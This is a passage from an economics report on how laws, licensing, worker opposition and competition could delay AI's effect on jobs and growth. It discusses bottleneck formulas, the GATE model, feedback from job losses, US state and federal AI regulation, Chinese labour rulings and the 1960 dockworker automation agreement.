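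A reserved share of 25% would be high, because the law allows AI to do much of what even licensed workers do. The share also has to weight each task by its importance to production, so the formula cannot use, without adjustment, the 12% of occupations that Americans in Friis and Riley's survey found repugnant to automate.

The type of rule affects h as well as f. In the earlier example of case reviews, the law still reserves the approval for a professional, but AI lets that professional finish 80 cases a day instead of 16. This raises h to 5 and the limit from 8.4 to 42. Minimum staffing rules, such as those for nurses, prevent most of this kind of gain.

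The formula also suggests why people in reserved jobs would defend them. In the example with ten times as much AI work, pay in the reserved tasks rises about ninefold if it reflects what an extra hour of work adds to output and nobody else can enter. That increase would give displaced workers a strong reason to demand entry and people already in those jobs a strong reason to keep them out.

### How many reserved tasks would prevent explosive growth

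Some economists think AI could cause explosive growth, usually defined as growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times recent rates. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used the bottleneck formula to examine when the tasks left to people would prevent such growth. They consider this quite plausible if people still do 25% of tasks and the elasticity is about 1/3. In that case output can double, or rise eightfold if everyone moves into the remaining tasks.

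They made this calculation for tasks that people keep doing because they cannot trust AI with them, but the arithmetic is the same if a law reserves the tasks for people. They regard both numbers as pessimistic. For work that customers want only humans to do, they find a share of 5% to 10% and an elasticity of 0.7 more realistic, which would let output grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. They acknowledge that they have no good information on how large the share would be.

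Whether a rise in output counts as explosive growth depends on how quickly it happens. At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years and rises eightfold in about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even a ten-thousandfold rise would not count as explosive if it were spread evenly over 80 years, since that is only about 12% a year. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but concede that long delays are possible.

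We can combine the two formulas by treating all the work AI has not yet taken over as the bottleneck, so that f = 1 − s(t). The next table shows the results for the four adoption curves above, assuming that r = −0.65, the supply of AI is unlimited for the tasks it has taken over, and nobody changes jobs.

| | Growth in the fastest year | When | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | about 50% | Year 6 | 8.4 times |
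| Start three years later | about 50% | Year 9 | 8.4 times |
| Half the speed | about 23% | Year 12 | 8.4 times |
| Lower ceiling | about 23% | Year 5 | 2.9 times |

A late start postpones explosive growth without weakening it. Halving the speed keeps growth below 30% in every year but leaves the final gain unchanged. The lower ceiling happens to produce the same peak growth rate as halving the speed, but the economy ends up with about a third of the output it reaches in the other two cases.

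Each task that opens up to AI also adds more than the one before. With r at −0.65, reducing the reserved share from 25% to 20% raises the limit on output from 8.4 to 12 times its original level, while reducing it from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 35 to 100 times. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly find that if AI takes over tasks at a constant rate, growth is slow at first and extremely fast towards the end. The last few restrictions could therefore hold back much of the gain.

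### Weak links in the American economy

The case for expecting less from AI depends largely on assuming a lower elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set it at 0.3, which makes r about −2.3. At that value, if the law reserved 25% of tasks for people and nobody changed jobs, unlimited AI would raise output by only about 80%.

They base this value on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which almost always find an elasticity below one. One review puts the average at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher, because the studies' estimates also include labour that firms replace by automating more tasks. They add that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would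 expect this if other, slower work limited what computers can contribute.

Jones and Tonetti's history of American automation gives a rough idea of how much a general freeze on new uses of machines would slow growth. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Better machines help little if firms can use them only for tasks that were already automated. The exact figure is doubtful, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms automated and when.

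Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The explosion comes only when machines take over the last tasks that depend on people. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), machines must take over the vast majority of these "weak links" before growth accelerates.

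Neither simulation includes laws that reserve tasks for people. Such laws would keep weak links in place, so a lasting restriction on even a small share of essential work should prevent the final growth explosion in this kind of model. It would make less difference in the slow scenario, where people still do much of the work in 2075.

### The GATE model

The formulas above take the amount of AI as given. *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, models the world economy and also explains where the AI comes from. Investment in chips and research produces more computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more "digital workers" for each task. Output then rises, which pays for more investment. An imaginary planner makes all these decisions for the whole world to maximise people's consumption over time.

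GATE uses the same kind of bottleneck formula, with a default r of −0.65. It also includes capital, which the simple version omits. By default, output depends on the combined work of people and AI raised to the power 0.65 and on capital raised to the power 0.35. If capital never grew, an 8.4-fold increase in work would therefore raise output only fourfold. GATE's planner does build more capital, but building it quickly costs extra.

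In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that under the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it can do about 50% to 70%. The default simulation predicted 23% growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also called for $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centre project.

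Users can switch on three frictions to make the model less aggressive. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of AI research, as a company might if competitors could copy its discoveries. Another makes investors unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's test, investors believed there was a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. The third stops people from changing jobs, so anyone whose task AI takes over stops contributing to output.

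With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho compare the 12% with the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century.

None of these frictions represents a law, a union contract or a customer who refuses to deal with AI. *GATE* leaves out regulations that could restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyers and judges, though Erdil and colleagues say they may add them later. The model also has no adoption lag, so once AI can do a task, the planner can use it as soon as there is enough computing power.

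The 12% growth rate therefore depends on rapid adoption. By the simple formula, unlimited AI on 40% of tasks would multiply output by at most 2.2 if nobody changed jobs. Reaching that level in seven years would require about 12% growth a year, but if licensing, negotiations and distrust stretched the same change over 25 years, growth would average about 3%. GATE helps estimate how fast AI could raise output if firms used everything it could do, but it doesn't show that output would grow as fast if people resisted adoption.

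### Criticism of GATE

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin wanted the model to include these policies, and in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* they discussed its lack of any setting for government choices. Benzell suggested adding one that would change how readily computing power turns into automation, to represent occupational licensing, other regulation or safety checks. A user could then compare a country that reserves a tenth of its tasks for people with one that reserves none.

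They also objected that the model does not let users be pessimistic enough. When Benzell entered the most cautious values it allows, it still predicted growth of about 10% in 2030. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at roughly one in a thousand, mainly because they doubted the economy could reorganise so quickly, even with very capable AI.

They also criticize GATE for applying a single elasticity of substitution to every pair of tasks, which makes trimming a hedge and driving a bus as hard to substitute for each other as any other two. Benzell thinks most tasks can probably replace each other fairly well, and that the few that cannot are the ones that hold the economy back. If so, it matters a great deal which tasks the law reserves for people. A rule that only a person may cut hair would have little effect outside hairdressing, but requiring a person to approve a building's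 design could hold up construction and everything that needs new buildings.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praised it and recommended publication, but thought many of its broad predictions might not hold if r could change over time. For example, AI that now makes experienced staff more productive may later supervise or replace them. Golub also suggested adding taxes and subsidies to the model, and asked for a fuller discussion of how its predictions are affected by leaving out new tasks that may appear as AI takes over old ones. He also asked what would happen if progress in software followed a logistic curve that only looks exponential so far.

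Some critics think GATE underestimates growth because it does not let AI improve technology outside computing and leaves out the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software. Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would force the model to produce the answer its builders wanted. This is a fair objection to arbitrary frictions, but it is weaker against existing restrictions, such as Illinois's therapy law, because a modeller can look up what they prohibit.

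### When displaced workers have to queue

GATE assumes that displaced workers either move to other tasks immediately or never work again. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models the intermediate case, in which workers need retraining but there are not enough places. It uses the logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, so AI eventually takes over the same amount of work however fast it spreads. Use climbs from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in 14.6 years in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast case.

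Annual job losses peak at 2.6% of the workforce in the slow case and nearly 9% in the fast one, because the peak is proportional to speed. If the retraining system can handle only the slower peak, a long queue forms in the fast case. People who finish retraining enter their new occupations at about the same time, which pushes down pay there. Some of those waiting give up and retire or claim disability benefits. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% in the slow case to 26% in the fast one.

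A delay can therefore prevent some loss of output as well as postpone gains. Levy Yeyati calculates that faster adoption would increase total market output only if AI raised labour productivity by at least 12% by the time adoption was complete. The threshold is 7.2% if the calculation also counts the value of free time to people who stop working. It falls to 3.4% with the largest retraining capacity in the study, so a government could reduce the losses from rapid adoption by paying for more retraining places.

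Gains as large as GATE's would easily exceed these thresholds, though the people who left work for good could still lose heavily. If AI's gains were modest, slower adoption might leave the country better off. Individual firms would have little reason to wait, because the cost of a longer queue falls on others. At the peak of the slow transition, each additional person who loses a job costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings.

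## Why the length of the delay is hard to estimate

A growth model can calculate the effect of a three-year delay, but the length of the delay has to be estimated separately. Estimates based on expert surveys are unstable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The implied gap between ability and use therefore fell from 104 years to 69 in one year. Wording may explain part of this instability, since different phrasings of the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

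### Opposition that grows with job losses

The delay is hard to estimate as a fixed lag because opposition to AI probably changes with the number of people who lose their jobs. As firms replace workers with AI, the workers and their unions press for restrictions, which slow further replacement. If job losses then fall, the pressure eases, legislators may relax the restrictions, and firms can start replacing people again.

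A simple version of this feedback loop is

d(t) = g − k × d(t − 1)

where d(t) is the percentage of jobs lost to AI in year t, g is the percentage that would be lost without opposition, and k is the strength of the reaction. If k is 0.5, each percentage point of job losses prevents half a point the next year. Losses cannot fall below zero. The table sets g at 4% and adds two other kinds of opposition. All the figures are invented.

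| Opposition | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| Moderate reaction to last year's losses (k = 0.5) | 4% | 2% | 3% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 17% |
| Strong reaction to last year's losses (k = 1) | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| Permanent ban once total losses reach 12% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
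| Early opposition that fades as people get used to AI | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 14.5% |

With a moderate reaction, the rate settles at about 2.7% a year, while a strong reaction makes it rise and fall in cycles. A ban causes a sudden stop, and early opposition causes a slow start. For the first three years, the economy heading for a ban looks exactly like the one without opposition, so a researcher who measured resistance in year 3 would find none. After six years, total losses are the same in the cycle and ban cases, but only the cycle allows further losses in year 7.

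The case of English threshing machines is close to a sudden stop, since the machines spread for decades before the riots of 1830. A 2017 version of Caprettini and Voth's paper reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting then slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The published article leaves out that finding, so the finding is weak evidence for how long the effect lasted.

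Experiments give mixed evidence on how strongly people react today. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed short videos to about 2,000 American and British managers. Those who watched one about AI displacing workers became much less willing to adopt or recommend AI. About two thirds of them were less willing than the average manager who had watched a neutral video. A video about AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect. The managers reported their intentions minutes after watching, and pressure from competitors might soon change their minds.

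Voters seem to react more weakly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Reading a pessimistic political statement about AI and automation raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share willing to sign a petition on the subject by about three points. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one, though only about 3% did. In an earlier American experiment, *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found that a story about automation did not increase support for government intervention, partly because people thought firms were justified in automating.

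Workers may respond more to a threat to their own job than to a general message. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched a language model do the task they performed most often. Watching it changed their support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

None of these studies can show how people would react to job losses of 4% a year, because nobody has seen AI cause losses on that scale. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Even the 2026 cuts amount to less than one American job in 1,000.

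Forecasts can also affect the delay they are meant to predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasts influence investment and regulation. If enough people believed a forecast of mass job losses, they might demand restrictions early enough to prove it wrong.

### Laws that change in jumps

Public concern can grow gradually, but a law usually passes or fails on a single day. In Minneapolis, two more votes to override the mayor's veto could have kept driverless taxis out of the city for years.

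Suppose a bill would delay a technology by ten years and has a 50% chance of passing. The expected delay is five years, but the actual delay will be either zero or ten. Lowering the estimated chance to 48% would shorten the expected delay by only 0.2 years, but a two-point shift in legislators' support could decide whether the bill passes.

A single accident can have a similar effect. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco after California suspended Cruise's permits, but if Cruise had been the only company there, the city might have gone without driverless taxis for much longer.

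Chance can matter even when all of a model's rules are known. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, Ray (2026) simulated a funding agency that uses AI when scientists refuse to review grant proposals. Identical agencies had different outcomes because of small early differences in how people behaved. Under one assumption about randomness, every agency had an unmanageable backlog, and chance affected only whether the public's trust recovered. Under a cruder assumption, about half the agencies recovered fully. The model describes research grants and has not been fitted to real data, so it is only an analogy for opposition to AI workers.

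There have also been too few past decisions to estimate the odds of a restriction well. If three of ten states passed one, the true chance of a state doing so could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. Even that range is too narrow if states copy each other's bills, because ten states would then provide fewer than ten independent observations.

Political speeches are an uncertain guide to which AI laws will pass. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the proposed responses to AI's effects on work, 55% were to encourage adoption and investment, 22% were to regulate or restrict AI, and only 2% were to compensate workers. Politicians are therefore already proposing restrictions before large job losses, but AI and work still took up less than 1% of speeches in 2026. Parties in government were also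 more favourable to AI than similar parties in opposition, so critics who win an election may restrict it less than their speeches suggest.

### Several obstacles at once

Suppose a bookkeeping firm wants an AI worker. The software will take three years to become reliable, the firm's insurer will refuse to cover AI errors for five years, and the staff will resist for two. If all three obstacles start now, the firm waits five years.

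Fixing the software or winning over the staff would not shorten the five-year wait, because the insurer would still not agree until year 5. Persuading the insurer would save two years, because the software would still not be ready until year 3. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the five years among technology, liability and staff opposition. The wait would grow to seven years if the staff started to resist only once the insurer agreed.

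A survey records only the reasons the owner gives, and the owner may not know which obstacle matters most. In the experiment by Merritt and colleagues, managers who saw the video about job losses came to see AI as both riskier and less beneficial, and each change explained about as much of their reluctance as the other. So a manager who was worried about the team's jobs might honestly say in a survey that AI was not useful enough.

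People can also misjudge how well a tool works. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current tools are much better, but users' opinions may still be much less reliable than measurements of their work.

Low investment in AI also does not show how long investors expect social friction to last. The investment recommended by the GATE model was far higher than anyone planned. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, but also that robots may be expensive, that investors may dislike uncertainty, or that the model may be wrong. They could not identify the main reason for the gap.

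### Choosing a past technology to compare

The choice of historical comparison can change an estimate by decades.

| Comparison | Time taken | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone switching at AT&T | 89 years from invention to the last manual exchange | AI might help with the reorganisation that caused much of the delay |
| Threshing machines in England | 44 years from invention to the 1830 riots | AI can spread as software, without a machine for every farm |
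| The internet | Under ten years, on average, from invention to a country's first real use | It seldom replaced whole jobs |
| Driverless taxis in New York | At least six years behind Phoenix | Most office software needs no permit or public street |

Many experts disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about whether comparisons with earlier technologies apply. According to Sarma and colleagues, those who expect rapid diffusion argue that very capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow its own adoption. Others expect regulatory approval, liability and opposition from workers to delay its adoption however capable it becomes. Today's data fit both views, because AI has gained users quickly but, like electricity in its early decades, has had no clear effect on national productivity.

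AI that helps to install itself would probably shorten some parts of the delay more than others. It could connect a firm's old accounting software to a new system and write the training manual, but union members would still have to ratify contracts and legislators would still have to pass laws. Suppose an older technology took 24 years of reorganisation, followed by six years of delay from law and opposition. If AI made the reorganisation four times faster, the total would fall from 30 years to 12, but the share caused by law and opposition would rise from a fifth to a half. Forecasters who rely on past technologies could therefore overestimate the total delay and underestimate that share.

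Opposition could also be stronger than in the recent past. Caprettini and Voth note that threshing machines quickly hit the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no new skilled jobs. Later technologies have tended to displace smaller groups, such as telephone operators and secretaries, more gradually. AI that could do most kinds of work might be more like the threshing machine than these later technologies. But farm labourers in 1830 could not vote, and today's workers have more ways to resist peacefully and more support if they lose their jobs.

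Very fast growth might change the institutions that now cause delays. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, argues that present institutions could not support growth of 30% a year, so anyone who predicts such growth is also implicitly predicting that institutions will change. If so, the time a licensing board takes to approve a product today may be a poor guide to how long approval would take in an economy growing that fast.

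### Averages that hide early and late effects

Even a correct average lag can mislead. The following invented example assumes that AI can already do all the work, but that the lag differs between kinds of work.

| Share of wages | Lag | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 25% | 8 years | 2 years |
| 15% | 15 years | 2.25 years |
| **100%** | | **5.45 years** |

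AI would reach most of the work, measured by wages, in year 2, but the last 15% would stay with people for almost ten years longer than the average delay suggests. A model that used the average would instead show no effect for more than five years, then a sudden change across the whole economy.

Using the average delay can therefore cause errors in both directions. Under the bottleneck formula from the previous section (r = −0.65, unlimited AI and nobody changing jobs), output could reach about four times its original level in year 2 and about 19 times in year 8. The limit on output would disappear only in year 15. The average delay would put the first gains more than three years too late and the end of the limit almost ten years too early.

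Studying only completed cases creates another bias. In year 5 of this example, every kind of work that had adopted AI would have taken two years to do so. Averaging those cases would give a lag of two years, because the slower 40% would not yet be in the data.

### Delays chosen to fit the answer

A forecaster who thinks GATE's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 is absurd could add an adoption lag and lengthen it until the model predicts 3%. But the lag would then be based on the forecaster's belief that growth will stay near 3%, so the result would not be evidence for that belief. Potlogea and Ho left GATE's extra frictions off by default because of this worry. However, leaving out adoption delays assumes a lag of zero, which also needs evidence.

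The FAI essay argues that calibrating growth models on historical data is often little more than curve fitting, because several theories can fit the same data. For example, computers may have raised growth less than many people hoped because firms were slow to adopt them, or because the work computers did not do limited output. Slow adoption would imply that more gains were still to come, but a lasting bottleneck might keep them small.

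A modeller can reduce this risk by choosing the lag before running the model and basing it on evidence other than growth data, such as the length of union contracts or the time driverless taxis took to get permits. Publishing results for several lags would also show readers how much the forecast depends on the lag.

### Data that could help

Better records of why firms cut jobs would make the delay somewhat easier to estimate. Three states now require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to Giella. In August 2026, legislators and unions urged New York's governor to sign a bill that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Such reports would still depend on employers' explanations, and a company might prefer to blame AI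 for cuts it made because sales were falling. They would also miss firms that wanted to replace workers with AI but did not.

Comparing changes in states with and without a law could provide stronger evidence. California has barred employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers (Dent 2026, *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*). In November 2026, New Jersey was still considering four bills on AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions (Brodner 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*). Suppose the share of employers using AI to manage staff rose from 20% to 26% in California after its law took effect, and from 18% to 28% in New Jersey over the same period. The estimated effect of California's law would be a reduction of four percentage points.

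This estimate assumes that AI use would otherwise have grown equally fast in both states. Researchers could check whether it grew equally fast in earlier years, but California's large technology industry makes the assumption doubtful. The estimate would also understate the law's effect if national employers followed California's rule everywhere, or overstate it if they moved work to New Jersey. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) raises a similar concern that a tax on automation could push the use of AI abroad if only one country adopted the tax.

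Researchers would also learn little about AI workers from California's law, because it does not stop employers from replacing people. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would be a better test of rules that reserve tasks for people. Researchers could compare therapists' use of AI, and their patients' waiting times, in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025.

An experiment could separate the effects of obstacles that occur together. Researchers could offer one group of bookkeeping firms insurance against AI errors, promise staff at a second group that nobody would lose their job, offer both to a third group, and neither to a fourth. If only the third group adopted AI, removing either obstacle alone would have looked useless. Assigning the offers at random would make the four groups similar in other ways, so the researchers would not have to rely on owners' explanations of why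 they had waited.

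## How barriers are removed, avoided or bought off

A bookkeeping firm might adopt AI if it had insurance against AI errors or a promise that nobody would lose their job, but it might do so faster if it were losing clients to a cheaper competitor.

### Competition from firms that use AI

If a firm charges clients $500 a month and spends $350 of that on wages, a new firm whose AI does most of the work could charge $250 and still make money. Once clients start to leave, refusing to automate no longer protects the older firm's staff, because the firm may close.

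The new firm also has no bookkeepers who might object and no old routines to give up. Rinehart (2025) told the US Congress in *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* that factories were slow to electrify partly because manufacturers did not want to throw away what they had learned about running steam-powered plants.

Competition can also loosen restrictive work rules. The economist James Schmitz studied iron ore mines in the United States and Canada, which had faced little foreign competition until Brazilian producers threatened their market in the early 1980s. Output per hour, which had barely grown for years, roughly doubled by the end of the decade. Schmitz attributes most of the gain to changes in work practices, such as letting machine operators do repairs that union contracts had reserved for other trades. The unions had little to gain by refusing these changes because mines were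 closing.

Firms may be unable to hold back from automating even if they would all prefer to. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, displaced workers spend less, which reduces every firm's revenue, but each firm still earns more by automating, regardless of what the others do. Suppose an industry has 20 firms, and replacing one worker saves a firm $10,000 a year but costs the industry $30,000 in lost sales. The firm bears only a twentieth of that loss, $1,500, so it gains $8,500. If all 20 firms replace a worker, each saves $10,000 but loses $30,000. A voluntary agreement not to automate would collapse, because each firm would gain by breaking it. The example exaggerates the losses for most industries, since workers spend little of their pay on what their own industry sells. The effect could be serious if many industries automated at once and the displaced workers did not find other jobs.

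Licences block much of the competition that would push professions to adopt AI. A company without a licence cannot legally undercut doctors on diagnosis, so the pressure has to come from other doctors who use AI to see more patients. Public ownership also blocks competition, because a school or a tax office does not close when a rival is cheaper, and government employs about one in seven American workers. Tight budgets may still push public bodies towards AI, but a legislature can choose to keep paying people, as California's has done for teachers.

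### Use without permission

People can often get help from AI without waiting for anyone to approve it. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. Since at least October 2025, its usage policies had barred tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional, though the company said ChatGPT would still help people understand health and legal information. Legal use is harder to count, because a question about a landlord may be a legal question or a request for help with a letter.

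Many employees get around their employers' restrictions on AI. In a survey that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% of British employees said they had used AI tools their employer had not approved, and 51% did so every week. Microsoft sells approved tools, so it benefits from drawing attention to unapproved ones. But a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering 48,000 people in 47 countries, also found that almost half of employees who used AI at work had broken company policy by the way they used it.

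Secret use of AI probably adds less to the economy than you would expect from the numbers. A bookkeeper who secretly uses a chatbot to finish 40 hours of work in 30 may keep the ten hours for herself. Her firm can't cut its prices or take on more clients, because it doesn't know it has spare capacity. She also can't connect the chatbot to the firm's accounts without someone noticing.

People also cannot use AI to get around a barrier if another institution has to accept the AI's output. For example, a patient can ask a chatbot to explain a rash, but a pharmacy will not fill a prescription written by the chatbot.

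Companies sometimes avoid the rules openly and get the law changed afterwards. Uber and Lyft began offering rides from ordinary drivers in California without taxi licences, and in 2013 the state created a new legal category for them. By then they had customers who would have objected to a ban. An AI company that tried this in medicine would take a bigger risk, because practising without a licence can be a crime and one death could turn the public against the company.

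### Trial schemes

Schemes like Utah's, which suspend rules for a few companies, are often called regulatory sandboxes. Rinehart recommends more of them for AI.

Britain's financial regulator opened an influential early sandbox in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it, compared with firms that had not yet entered. Investors may have taken admission as a sign that the regulator would eventually approve the product. The extra capital helps young companies, but it doesn't show that they are close to replacing a profession's work.

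A sandbox also applies only to rules its own government controls. Utah can waive its prescribing rules, but it cannot make an insurer cover the software or waive Nevada's requirement that patients there use a Nevada prescriber.

### Preemption of state AI laws

Rinehart argues that the patchwork of state AI laws is the main regulatory danger and that Congress should respond with narrow preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on a limited set of subjects. Since December 2025, the federal government has tried several ways to do this.

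| Date | Federal step | Legal position by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation |
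| June 2026 | A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years | Not enacted |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would give way where they conflict with federal regulation | A proposal |
| November 2026 | Trahan called for the pair's FRONTIER Act to let stricter state laws stand | Not enacted |

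Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the June draft, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported the other steps. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed the administration at each stage, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without Congress.

Legal pressure may lead a state to weaken its AI rules even without a federal statute overriding them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once, so they might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

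The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would remove few of the obstacles to using AI to do people's work. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, and most rules that reserve work for people apply to those businesses. Illinois could probably keep its ban on AI therapy, and California its rules on using software to fire workers.

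Trahan's version, known as floor preemption, could add rules in some states, because those with weaker laws or none would have to meet the federal standard, while stricter states would keep their own. A bill that only overrides state laws is less likely because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

### Rivalry between countries

Fear of falling behind another country can persuade a government to overrule opposition at home, as Russia's did after its defeat in the Crimean War. This fear gives governments a strong reason not to slow the development of AI, which has military uses, but a much weaker reason to drop a rule that a human must sign a tax return. Rivalry can also slow adoption abroad, since governments try to keep technology from their competitors. Britain once banned machinery exports, and the United States now restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

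In August 2025, China's State Council set a goal of more than 70% "penetration" for AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. But the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 70% without replacing any workers. More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

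The Chinese government also wants to limit job losses. Guidelines it published in October 2026 call for introducing AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. In industries that employ many people, officials should manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. The guidelines also call for assessing the risk to jobs from high-impact AI projects (Zhang and Fan, 2026, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*). They only encourage employers to warn staff and help them find new work, so their effect will depend largely on how hard local officials push.

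### What the Chinese courts decided

Reports that Chinese courts have banned firms from replacing workers with AI are exaggerated. The best-known case concerns Zhou, who checked the output of language models for a technology company in Hangzhou and earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, a little over a year's pay.

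Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration. He won, and the company lost both its lawsuit and its appeal. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), an employer may end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The appeal court held that the company's reasons did not amount to such a change, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. A Beijing arbitration panel had ruled similarly for a map data worker, because adopting AI was the employer's own choice.

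Neither decision stopped a company from using AI for the work, but both made one legal ground for dismissal harder to use, which makes replacing someone more expensive. If AI costs almost nothing and saves Zhou's salary of 300,000 yuan a year, a company that has to pay an extra year's salary in compensation breaks even a year later. Other Chinese courts need not follow the Hangzhou ruling, though courts publish such cases as guidance. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) notes that weak profits give firms a strong reason to keep cutting costs.

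### Paying workers to accept change

An employer or government can also pay the people who would lose out. Politicians usually prefer to offer retraining, but its record is mixed. Benjamin Hyman found that American workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade earned about $50,000 more over ten years if they got retraining and income support through a federal programme, though the advantage had faded by the end of that period. An earlier official evaluation found that participants earned less than similar workers after four years.

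Robusto (2025) points out in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* that retraining is also less useful if AI affects many industries at once, because it is hard to know which skills will last. He adds that governments normally fund unemployment benefits through a tax on employing people, so more generous benefits give firms another reason to automate unless governments tax labour-saving machines too.

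Employers can deal with worker opposition by guaranteeing jobs, buying workers out or sharing the savings. Dockworkers on the American West Coast negotiated all three in 1960. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had spent decades winning rules that required large work crews, limited the weight of each load and made men handle some cargo twice. Its leaders thought machines would come anyway, so they decided to give up the rules while employers would still pay to be rid of them.

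Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the union gave up most of those restrictions. In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, plus $1.5 million they had already promised, for a total of $29 million. The roughly 15,000 fully registered dockworkers got three benefits.

| Benefit | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Job guarantee | No layoffs because of the new methods, and a minimum weekly income if these reduced the work available |
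| Buyout | $7,920 on retirement at 65 after 25 years' service, or monthly payments for those who left from age 62 |
| Shared gains | A fund that employers paid into every year, whether or not anyone lost work |

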